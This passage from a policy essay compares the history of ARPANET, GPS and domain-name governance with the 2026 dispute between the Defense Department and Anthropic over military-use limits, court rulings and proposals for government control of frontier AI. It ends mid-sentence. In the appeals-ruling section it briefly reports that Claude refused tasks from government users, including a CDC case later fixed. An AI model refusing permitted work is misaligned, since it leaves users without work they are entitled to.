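The 1996 policy also created a board, chaired jointly by the Defense and Transportation departments, to give civilian users an equal voice. But as Weeden describes it, the Defense Department kept complete control of the GPS budget and moved slowly on decisions it disliked. Defense officials thought civilian agencies should pay for civilian features, and some saw civilian users as free riders. The Transportation Department had too little money to pay and could not get the other civilian agencies to agree on what they wanted. Defense officials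 revived an old idea of charging users, but fees might have driven people to foreign systems.

President George W. Bush replaced the board in 2004 with a committee of deputy secretaries and provided for civilian funding of some additions. Its members now include the State, Commerce and Agriculture departments, NASA and the intelligence director's office, according to Martin's *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) Policy Update* (2026). The committee guides policy, but the Space Force operates the satellites and issues the main contracts. In November 2026 the military planned to award its next ground-control maintenance contract in mid-2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026).

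Civilian staff also work with the program day to day. Analysts at the Volpe Center, a research office of the Transportation Department, act as liaisons to the Space Force. The center says they helped trace problems that military tests had exposed in some civilian receivers and worked out how to protect aviation (Volpe Center, 2026).

The civilian upgrades have been slow. In April 2026, the new L5 signal, meant for uses such as aviation where lives depend on accuracy, still had no full service. *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (Mediate, 2026), a Space Force briefing, listed it as "unhealthy" and to be used at the user's own risk. Full service needs 24 satellites that carry the signal, and a launch that month brought the number to 21. It also needs ground equipment to monitor the signal, but the Defense Department canceled its new ground control system the same month, after spending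 about $6.27 billion, because testing had found too many problems (GPS World).

Budget control can explain why civilian requests waited in the early 2000s. The later delays look more like the result of a troubled defense program than of military neglect. The program's problems hurt everyone who relied on it, including the military, whose own new signal depended on the same canceled system.

### Rival systems

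Other countries did not want to rely on a GPS signal that the US military could degrade. Pace, Frost and colleagues warned in *The Global Positioning System*, a 1995 RAND study, that the United States could lose the economic and diplomatic benefits of its investment if it proved unreliable. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* that users from Japan to Europe were already considering alternatives.

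Europe had explored sharing in GPS or building an international system, and the United States had blocked both. The European Union started its own system, Galileo, in 1999, and American attempts to talk the Europeans out of it strengthened their support. The plan included a protected service on the same frequencies as the new American military signal, so that the United States could not jam one without jamming the other. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, asked European defense ministers to intervene, but they did not control the program. A 2004 agreement moved the protected service off the American military signal's frequencies and made the GPS and Galileo civilian signals work together.

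Europe's Galileo system began service in 2016 and reached full capacity in 2024. China completed its global system, BeiDou, in 2020, and Japan and India run regional ones. The blurring of civilian GPS signals was only one reason for building these systems. The Soviet Union had begun GLONASS for its own purposes, and Europe also wanted an independent space industry. Galileo continued after the blurring ended, which suggests that its supporters cared more about independence than accuracy.

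Competition has helped users. A modern phone combines signals from several systems, so it finds its position faster and more accurately, and errors in one system are easier to detect. But the civilian signals now use nearby frequencies, so a jammer can block them all at once. Weeden also notes that the US military has had less reason to protect civilian signals against attack, since it wants to be able to deny them to enemies. A 2024 report that Weeden cites found false GPS signals affecting more than 1,500 flights a day.

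### Sharing control compared with transferring it

The Defense Department still provides most of the funding for GPS and handles all of its basic operation, while the president has final authority. Civilians gained a large say over the rules of use. Presidents promised free access, ended the deliberate blurring of the civilian signal, and put civilian departments on the GPS policy committee. This arrangement has worked well enough for more than six billion users and costs American taxpayers about $2 billion a year. No company has had a chance to profit from an exclusive license, as Network Solutions did.

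A complete handover of GPS would have been much harder than it was with the ARPANET. DCA could divide that network and give military users their own, but the same GPS satellites serve soldiers and civilians. Partial separation still helped, because once the military had its own signals and could block others locally, it no longer needed to degrade everyone's service. Similarly, creating MILNET had let the department stop managing researchers under military rules.

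Shared control of GPS gave civilian agencies little power over the budget and foreign governments no vote. Those governments could launch their own satellites, and users benefited because receivers can combine the signals. Other governments had no comparable alternative to the root zone, so they had more reason to press the United States to give up its role.

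## How the Defense Department is involved in frontier AI now

The Defense Department paid for the ARPANET and still runs GPS, but private companies train frontier AI models, mostly with private money. The department buys access to these models. In 2026 it excluded one of the leading companies, Anthropic, from its supply chain in a dispute over two limits on military use.

Who holds each kind of control now depends on whether a model is running on the department's own networks:

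| Kind of control | Frontier models in general | Copies on Defense Department networks |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Investors and customers | The department, as one customer |
| Operation | The companies and their cloud providers | Cloud providers, contractors and the department |
| Rules of use | Each company's usage policy | Mostly the department, under "any lawful use" terms |
| Final authority | The companies, although the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 | The department, subject to the courts |

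### Funding

In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to adapt AI to the department's work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the agreement in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the department. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value at about the same time.

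For now, the department's payments are a minor source of the companies' money. Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors that September, so even the full $200 million would have equaled about 1.5 percent of that round. Some people have proposed a national AI project, which would change this balance.

The ARPANET was also a small item, but in the budget of the agency that paid for it. According to estimates in the 1974 study of the network's future, the ARPANET took between 0.4 and 1.2 percent of ARPA's spending over four years, depending on whether the total includes host connections and management. ARPA covered almost the whole cost, so it could have closed the network by ending the payments, whereas Anthropic would only have lost a customer if the Defense Department had stopped paying.

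The department has more financial power over Anthropic through its contractors than through its own agreement with the company. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that this and the related measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," many times the value of the agreement. Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence against this estimate. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the announcement, and she answered that her earlier order blocking the measures had protected the company.

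### Operation

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Defense Department has used versions called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Once Anthropic delivers a model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or read what military users type. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it. Bolt Beranek and Newman had far more power over the ARPANET because it could load new software into every switch from its control center.

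The department's own platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, first offered Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the platform (OpenAI (2026), *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). Months of security testing followed, according to Tucker (2026), *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31 (Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By July, the platform already had almost 1.7 million users out of about 3 million eligible military and civilian staff (Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

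Classified networks have a different set of suppliers. On May 1 the department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Several of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so the department has fewer than eight competing frontier models to choose from.

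Anthropic was conspicuously absent. Hegseth had allowed six months to replace Claude, but the work took longer. In September the department's chief technology officer said that about 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

### Two limits on military use

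Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for defense customers, who by January 2026 could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were only contract terms, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model.

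The argument began in the fall of 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, and a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

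The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. This did not answer Amodei's concern that the law would allow too much surveillance, but it did narrow the dispute to who would decide what the limits meant in practice.

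Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the negotiations with two incidents in mind. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Judge Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

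The worry behind these examples is reasonable, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work, and a supplier who can refuse a request during an operation adds risk. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the department in court. He argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical technology should not reserve control over lawful military uses. However, Anthropic's limits were narrow and known in advance, and the real-time call Michael described was for uses the contract already ruled out.

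### The designation

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from defense work on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without limits.

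Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and the ban on contractors about an hour later. On March 2, Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation. Hegseth signed the formal finding on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

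The department used two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
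| While the case ran | Judge Lin blocked the designation in March | The court refused in April to suspend it |
| Ruling | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25 |

### The California ruling

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk, because Congress had written the law with hostile actors in mind. Nothing in the record showed that the department had considered milder measures, though the law required it to.

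Her strongest evidence was that the government kept changing its explanation. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, and repeated the warning in a sworn statement on March 17. A week later he dropped it, and government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, so the remaining difference was that the department did not trust Anthropic.

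The government's dealings with the company made that distrust harder to believe. Besides Michael's friendly email, Judge Lin pointed to talks in April about Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time. News reports then said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it.

She set aside the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice," so it could still end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

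### The appeals ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "any person" includes a well-meaning American company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account from a small news site, reports that a supplier can therefore create a risk, whatever its motives, by limiting what its product does.

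The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but reasoned that the company still shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Claude had also refused tasks from government users more than once. In one well-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

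On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because the company favored AI regulation. The majority also held that the late notice had not harmed Anthropic, since the company had argued its case to Hegseth afterward and lost.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage," and concluded that it covers only deliberate and deceptive acts. On her reading, an openly stated contract limit does not qualify because it is neither hidden nor hostile. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat."

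The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they apply laws with different definitions. The appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. The rulings do disagree about why the department acted, and the evidence is mixed. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons, which supports Judge Lin. But the deadline concerned only the contract term, and Michael was still willing to sign a deal after the designation, which fits the majority's account better. His willingness weakens the department's case under either account, because it suggests that officials did not think Anthropic was too dangerous to use.

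The department's best practical argument is that ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from military use, because the model also reached the military inside other companies' products. The majority accepted that checking each contractor's use would be slow and uncertain. This justifies a rule about products the department buys, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all, which Judge Lin blocked and the appeals court did not restore.

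The practical position has changed little since MeriTalk described it in April. Anthropic cannot supply the Defense Department, and contractors cannot use Claude in their defense work, though they can use it for other customers. Civilian agencies may buy Claude.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, noting that it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence, but the split vote and the conflicting ruling in California also make a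 rehearing more likely.

### What other companies accepted

The department says it will use the eight companies' technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use," according to DW. This is close to the wording Anthropic refused. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

It is hard to tell whether the agreements contain any further limits. In a July letter to the department, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual safeguards. OpenAI's deal, announced within hours of the break with Anthropic, reportedly included a "safety layer." Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked message to employees, but he was describing a rival's contract. The rules for earlier networks were easier to examine. DCA sent its ARPANET rules to every user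 in 1975, and anyone could read and criticize NSF's acceptable use policy.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of the companies that signed, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A group of former service secretaries also filed a brief supporting the company.

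Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June went beyond contract terms by requiring suppliers to get government approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that the armed forces depend on. The rule addresses Michael's original fear of a sudden shutdown and applies to every supplier, so it weakens the case for singling out one company. It also gives the government a veto over changes to its copies, much as DCA controlled every ARPANET switch, whichever agency owned it.

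European companies would not face such a designation. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

### Who can stop a release

Outside the military's networks, the companies still decide when to release a model. The government's main attempt to influence them is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, which all have agreements for classified networks, did not sign it.

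The accord had no dates at first. After a meeting in early December the White House published these, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

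The companies write the standards and hire the auditors, and the auditors have no deadline. The commitments don't give auditors or officials the power to block a release. The accord could still matter, because an unfavorable audit would give a company's board a reason to delay a model and make it harder for the company to claim ignorance later.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates, and the other officials at the meeting included the president's science adviser. The task force is not part of the Defense Department, but one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the department official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo against it. The department therefore has a say in the safety commitments of companies whose models it buys, including one it is fighting in court.

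The government stopped access to models more directly in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two of them and developers in India lost access overnight, according to Constantin. He does not say which law the order relied on. So the White House can halt a model at least sometimes, even though no agency has a general power to approve releases. A company that refused such an order would probably have to challenge it in court.

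The administration has not decided whether to go beyond the accord. The vice president said on the day of the accord that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

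## What the history suggests for frontier AI, and where the comparison fails

The largest difference between the internet and frontier AI is the order in which government and industry got involved. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that the US government built the internet's foundations while private investors waited to see whether the network would make money. When companies came in, federal agencies were already helping to set its standards and decide who could use it. With AI, technology companies saw the commercial value early and already had the data, the programmers and the computers. Kim cites an estimate that industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024.

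Kim makes the government's early role sound more deliberate than it was. ARPA left the ARPANET's protocols to an informal group of researchers, and NSF closed its backbone without requiring the carriers to connect with each other. But Kim is right about the order of events. In each of the six transfers, a government body already held something it could pass on. The Defense Department holds little of frontier AI outside its own networks, so the question is instead how far the military should enter a technology that private companies already run.

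The order also affects what officials know. ARPA hired the people who built the ARPANET and could ask them how it worked. Governments today mostly observe AI from outside the companies that build it, and Kim points out that even those companies learn what a model can do only after training it.

### Other differences

The internet spread because everyone used the same protocols. The Defense Department lost nothing by publishing TCP/IP, which became more useful with each network that adopted it. An AI company, by contrast, has an incentive to keep its model's weights private, because these numbers, which training produces and which determine how the model behaves, are its main asset. *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, by Vinton Cerf and Ericsson executive Mallik Tatipamula in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes applying the internet's open standards approach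 to AI so that systems from different companies can work together. The standards would cover the connections between models, and companies would keep control of the models themselves.

Frontier AI also involves far more money. NSF spent $57.9 million on NSFNET over seven and a half years. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents project a $14 billion loss for 2026 alone, about 240 times as much before adjusting for inflation. ARPA could run a national network from a small part of its budget, but no agency could quietly support a frontier AI company that way.

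Rivalry between states was weaker when the United States gave up its oversight of the internet's root zone than it is now. It did so partly so that other countries would keep using the same root zone, but few governments want to share a single AI system. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. A government that sees itself in a race has less reason to give up control.

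Finally, wider access may make AI more dangerous. The early ARPANET's unauthorized users were mostly a nuisance, and NSF did not have to consider whether connecting another college would help someone build a weapon. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that AI's worst harms could come after release, when people use a public model to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure. A company can close a customer's account, but it cannot recall a model after publishing the weights. The size of this danger is uncertain, and wider access also helps those defending against such attacks.

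These differences rule out copying any of the six transfers. Five narrower lessons might still carry over.

### Giving the military its own system

MILNET let the Defense Department set strict rules for its own users without imposing them on researchers. Armed forces also built their own satellite systems, while Intelsat, the international organization that the United States and its allies created in 1964 to run a global satellite system, served mostly commercial users, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

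AI seems well suited to this approach, because copying a model is cheap. Unlike with GPS, the department can run its own copy without touching anyone else's. A copy is only a partial separation, though, since the company that trained the model still shaped its behavior. There are at least three degrees:

| What the military has | What it controls | What it still needs from the company |
|---|---|---|
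| Its own copy | Who uses the model, and when | The model's behavior and every new version |
| Its own version, with extra training | Some of the behavior as well | The underlying model and usually the staff to retrain it |
| Its own model, trained from the start | Almost everything | Possibly nothing, if it can hire the researchers and buy the chips |

The department's present arrangements fall in the first two rows. The third is closest to MILNET but would be hard to sustain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that training a frontier model in 2024 cost $10 million to $100 million, or nearer $1 billion including the full cost of the equipment. A newer model would overtake that model within months. MILNET used technology that had already worked for a decade, and the whole Defense Data Network still cost more than twice its original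 estimate.

So for now separation mostly means separate rules. The department would decide how to use its own copies and would have no say over the civilian ones, which is roughly where the courts have left its dispute with Anthropic. It is less clear how Hegseth's threat to compel the company under the Defense Production Act would affect separation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, writes that the legal answer depends on what exactly the government demands. The effect on separation depends on that too. An order to supply an existing model on new terms would leave the civilian version alone, while an order to train a different model would take researchers and computers away from it.

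Separating military from civilian systems protects civilians from military rules but does not limit what the military does to civilians. This mattered less with MILNET, which carried the Defense Department's own messages. If the department used AI for mass surveillance, it would do so on its own copy, where the company could not see it. Someone outside the department would still have to set limits. Congress is better placed to do this than a supplier, whose terms last only as long as its contract, but Congress would have to act first.

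### Having several suppliers before the state steps back

NSF could close its backbone because commercial carriers were already selling the same service. In AI, the lesson about having alternative suppliers applies first to the government as a buyer. The department took months to replace Claude on its classified networks. If it could have switched quickly, the supplier would have had less power over it, and there would have been less reason to treat a contract dispute as a security threat.

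The Brookings essay *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) argues that policy choices made the internet open. These included a 1956 antitrust settlement that opened AT&T's patents, and rules that gave everyone equal access to telephone lines. The essay calls for the government to act on AI before a few companies' control of chips, cloud computing and models becomes permanent.

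Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, see more competition, with the leading models close to interchangeable and free alternatives only a few months behind. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on between one and three companies. Both accounts can be right, because several competing AI developers may all rely on the same chip manufacturer.

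However, competition among more suppliers may make AI less safe, because developers who fear losing their lead have a reason to shorten their tests. The backbone carriers did not have this problem. Merging the Western efforts could ease that pressure. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines this option for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all kinds of work. It finds the overall effect very unclear, partly because China might speed up in response, and tentatively concludes that a merger would be worse because it would concentrate power.

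Having several suppliers also does not guarantee a choice of rules. If the department demands the same terms from every company, having five suppliers gives it better prices and more reliable service, but the public still gets only one set of limits.

### Settling who holds a single point of control

The fight over .com grew out of an agreement that did not say who would benefit if the registry became valuable. Milton Mueller, a historian of the domain name system, puts less weight on money. He says in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix, 2025) that the business was fairly small and that people fought because they saw the system as the one central point from which someone could control the internet. The $21 billion price of Network Solutions suggests that he understates the role of money, but both motives gave people reason to fight over what the agreement had left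 unsettled.

AI has no root zone, but control could concentrate in a few places, including chip production and any future power to approve a model before release. The June 2026 order that suspended two Anthropic models exercised an early version of that power.

Cerf and Tatipamula want neutral registries to keep identifiers for AI models and agents. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.) If agents come to need a registered identity before they can deal with banks or shops, the registry would be much like .com, cheap to run and very hard to replace. Its founders could use the first contract to limit fees, say who owns the records and require regular competition for the job.

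This advice is difficult to follow because nobody knows in advance which positions will matter. The researchers who started handing out names in the 1970s could not have guessed what .com would be worth. Some positions in AI are also valuable already. OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion in March 2026, so settling who controls the leading companies now would mean taking something from their owners. The lesson therefore works better for new institutions, which can easily include a clause that takes effect only if the position becomes valuable.

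### Ending temporary oversight

The Commerce Department's deadline for giving up the domain name system had no legal force, and nothing happened when the date passed. The expiry date in NTIA's contract with ICANN worked better, because those who wanted oversight to continue had to get the contract renewed.

Intelsat shows a different method. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Other countries accepted this because the agreement obliged the United States to call new negotiations, which began in 1969. The permanent terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent. The American company that managed the system also lost that role, after a transition that lasted until 1979. Forethought describes the bargain as one in which the United States got speed and favorable terms at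 first in return for a worse position later.

The conditions for ending government control can matter as much as the deadline. Mueller credits the US government with requiring ICANN to reform before the 2016 transfer, a requirement that produced the community's new powers. An emergency order to suspend an AI model could expire after a fixed time unless officials justified it again, and it could list the tests that the company must pass to end it sooner. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. That limits the length of each review, but a time limit on the program would be a separate decision.

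An end date can also arrive while the danger is still there. And Intelsat's later terms depended on American self-interest, because a global satellite system needed ground stations in other countries. A government that controlled the first AGI might not need anybody's cooperation, so it would have little reason to keep a promise to renegotiate. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tries to address this. Its draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Until then, each founding country could shut down the project's data centers, and the model weights would be encrypted and divided among the founding countries.

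The physical safeguards are more convincing than the date. Five years after AGI, the interim arrangement may already have decided who holds power.

### Making decisions in public

NSF met much less resistance over the backbone once it published its plans. The closed transfers of 1975 and 1983 also caused little protest, but few outsiders had a stake in them. AI affects many more people than the ARPANET did, so it resembles the later cases.

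ICANN's history suggests that letting the public participate in an institution's decisions does not by itself make the institution accountable. Mueller recalls that Postel chose the first board "somewhat secretly, somewhat arbitrarily." He says ICANN then offered endless working groups and comment periods in place of real checks on its board, and abolished elections after voters chose some of its critics. Participation also takes time and money, so specialists and companies with a commercial interest tend to dominate it. A public comment period on AI contracts would probably attract similar participants.

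The need for military secrecy and for protecting model weights from theft justifies hiding technical details and particular operations, but not the rules, which DCA shared with every ARPANET user. Belfield gives two examples of the harm secrecy can do. The Manhattan Project kept part of its money in an account hidden from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. During the Cold War, secrecy contributed to false alarms, such as the "missile gap," that encouraged the arms race. Publishing the contract terms for military AI would place little burden on the department, and Congress could require it without affecting operations.

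### ICANN as a model for AI

According to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, Mueller ends his 2025 book by warning against assuming that governments are the best answer to fears about AI. He argues that states often turn technology into a weapon or put surveillance ahead of the public good, and ICANN is his main example of a private body that has avoided this. He suggests exploring industry self-regulation, bodies that include all the groups concerned, and new cross-border arrangements.

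ICANN is good evidence that a private body can resist governments, but weaker evidence that one can restrain powerful companies. ICANN's contracts are hard to refuse because it controls the single list, but an AI company needs nothing comparable to train or release a model. Mueller partly concedes the point in his interview with Hendrix, saying that private institutions do not look able to impose hard rules on some activities. He does not expect nation-states to agree on such rules either, and says he does not know where a better balance will come from.

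Charles Mok, a Stanford scholar and Internet Society trustee with long experience of ICANN, argues in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that the internet and AI call for different treatment. Domain names need a single list, and the fees for them pay for ICANN and its open meetings. AI has neither feature, and Mok doubts that any sane person wants "one world, one AI." He also thinks people often confuse open standards with openly published models. He would still carry over the sharing of power, because civil society had a place in ICANN from the start and has almost none in AI governance.

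Sophia Bekele, the .africa applicant, replied on CircleID that Mok was offering ICANN as a model despite its record of leaving successful complainants without a remedy. She wrote that ICANN's job was always narrow and technical, and never covered content, data or markets. She argued that an AI institution would need a forum that could examine misconduct by staff as well as board decisions, and that developing countries would have to help write the rules. Mok answered that she had misread him and that he had said ICANN could not be a model. Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which he called it a "potential model."

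They disagree mostly about Mok's earlier opinion and how much credit ICANN deserves. Neither now recommends copying ICANN. Their arguments are persuasive for AI models in general, but a registry of AI agents would have the features Mok describes, a single list and income from fees. ICANN would be a sensible starting point for that registry, if the new body also had the power to grant a remedy.

### Public rules and an allied project

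Kim would rather governments regulate how companies use AI than own it, and takes the regulation of genetically modified crops as a model. When these crops reached the market in the 1990s, governments regulated them instead of setting up rival breeding programs. They decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to show that a product was safe before its release. For AI, Kim suggests conditions on its use in public services and critical infrastructure, transparency standards for how companies train and test their models, and rules for automated decisions about jobs, credit and benefits.

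This suits the order of events better than any of the internet transfers, because the government does not need to own or operate anything. Like NSF's acceptable use policy, it controls use, but it has a regulator's power behind it. Its weakness is that rules that apply when a product reaches the public do nothing about a model that someone steals beforehand or that a company uses only internally. Crops also have a known purpose, while Kim herself says that nobody knows what AI will become.

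Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants governments involved earlier. He proposes that national regulators assess large training runs before they start. An international AI agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would check the regulators, and countries it had not certified could not import the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield mentions the internet and GPS as American defense projects that became civilian, but he thinks the F-35 fighter program is a closer match. Allies paid into it and received access according to their contribution. He also notes its notorious delays and overspending.

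Belfield ranks an allied project, a purely national project and private development on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and safety, the national project first on security, and private development first on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he says the field has no consensus. His case also assumes that progress will keep requiring much larger computers, and he accepts that it would be weaker if better algorithms reduced that need.

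Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and to notify or consult its partners. Other countries had roughly that position in the domain name system before 2016, and they objected to it for more than a decade. Allies could withdraw their money and chip-making equipment, which gives them more power than they had over the root zone. Still, he may overrate the project's legitimacy if the partners have no vote. Forethought's plan would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, but releasing weights and other major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries.

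Politics is a larger obstacle for now. At a summit in India in February 2026, the US delegation rejected global governance of AI, according to Bekele, even though the United States was one of the summit declaration's 88 signatories.

### The case for a government-led project

People want the US government to lead AI development for very different reasons, one of which is security. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025), a think tank memo, calls for "moonshot" programs modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay, that the government would end up in charge because a startup cannot defend itself against all-out espionage. Belfield supplies some evidence of this weakness, reporting that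 in 2024 no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels. RAND reserves the top two for protection against hostile states.

Another group wants the public to share the profits and the power. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make the largest AI companies give half their stock to a public fund, with voting rights and board seats. President Trump said the same week that the government might take stakes in the companies. OpenAI offered 5 percent, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Schneier and his coauthor Nathan Sanders propose that, if the stock market turns against OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should convert their research into national laboratories and run their computers like local water or power utilities. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*,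 would seize the companies without a bailout because he considers them dangerous and sees them becoming part of the security state.

These proposals would move different kinds of control. Only some of them would give the government a say in how people use AI:

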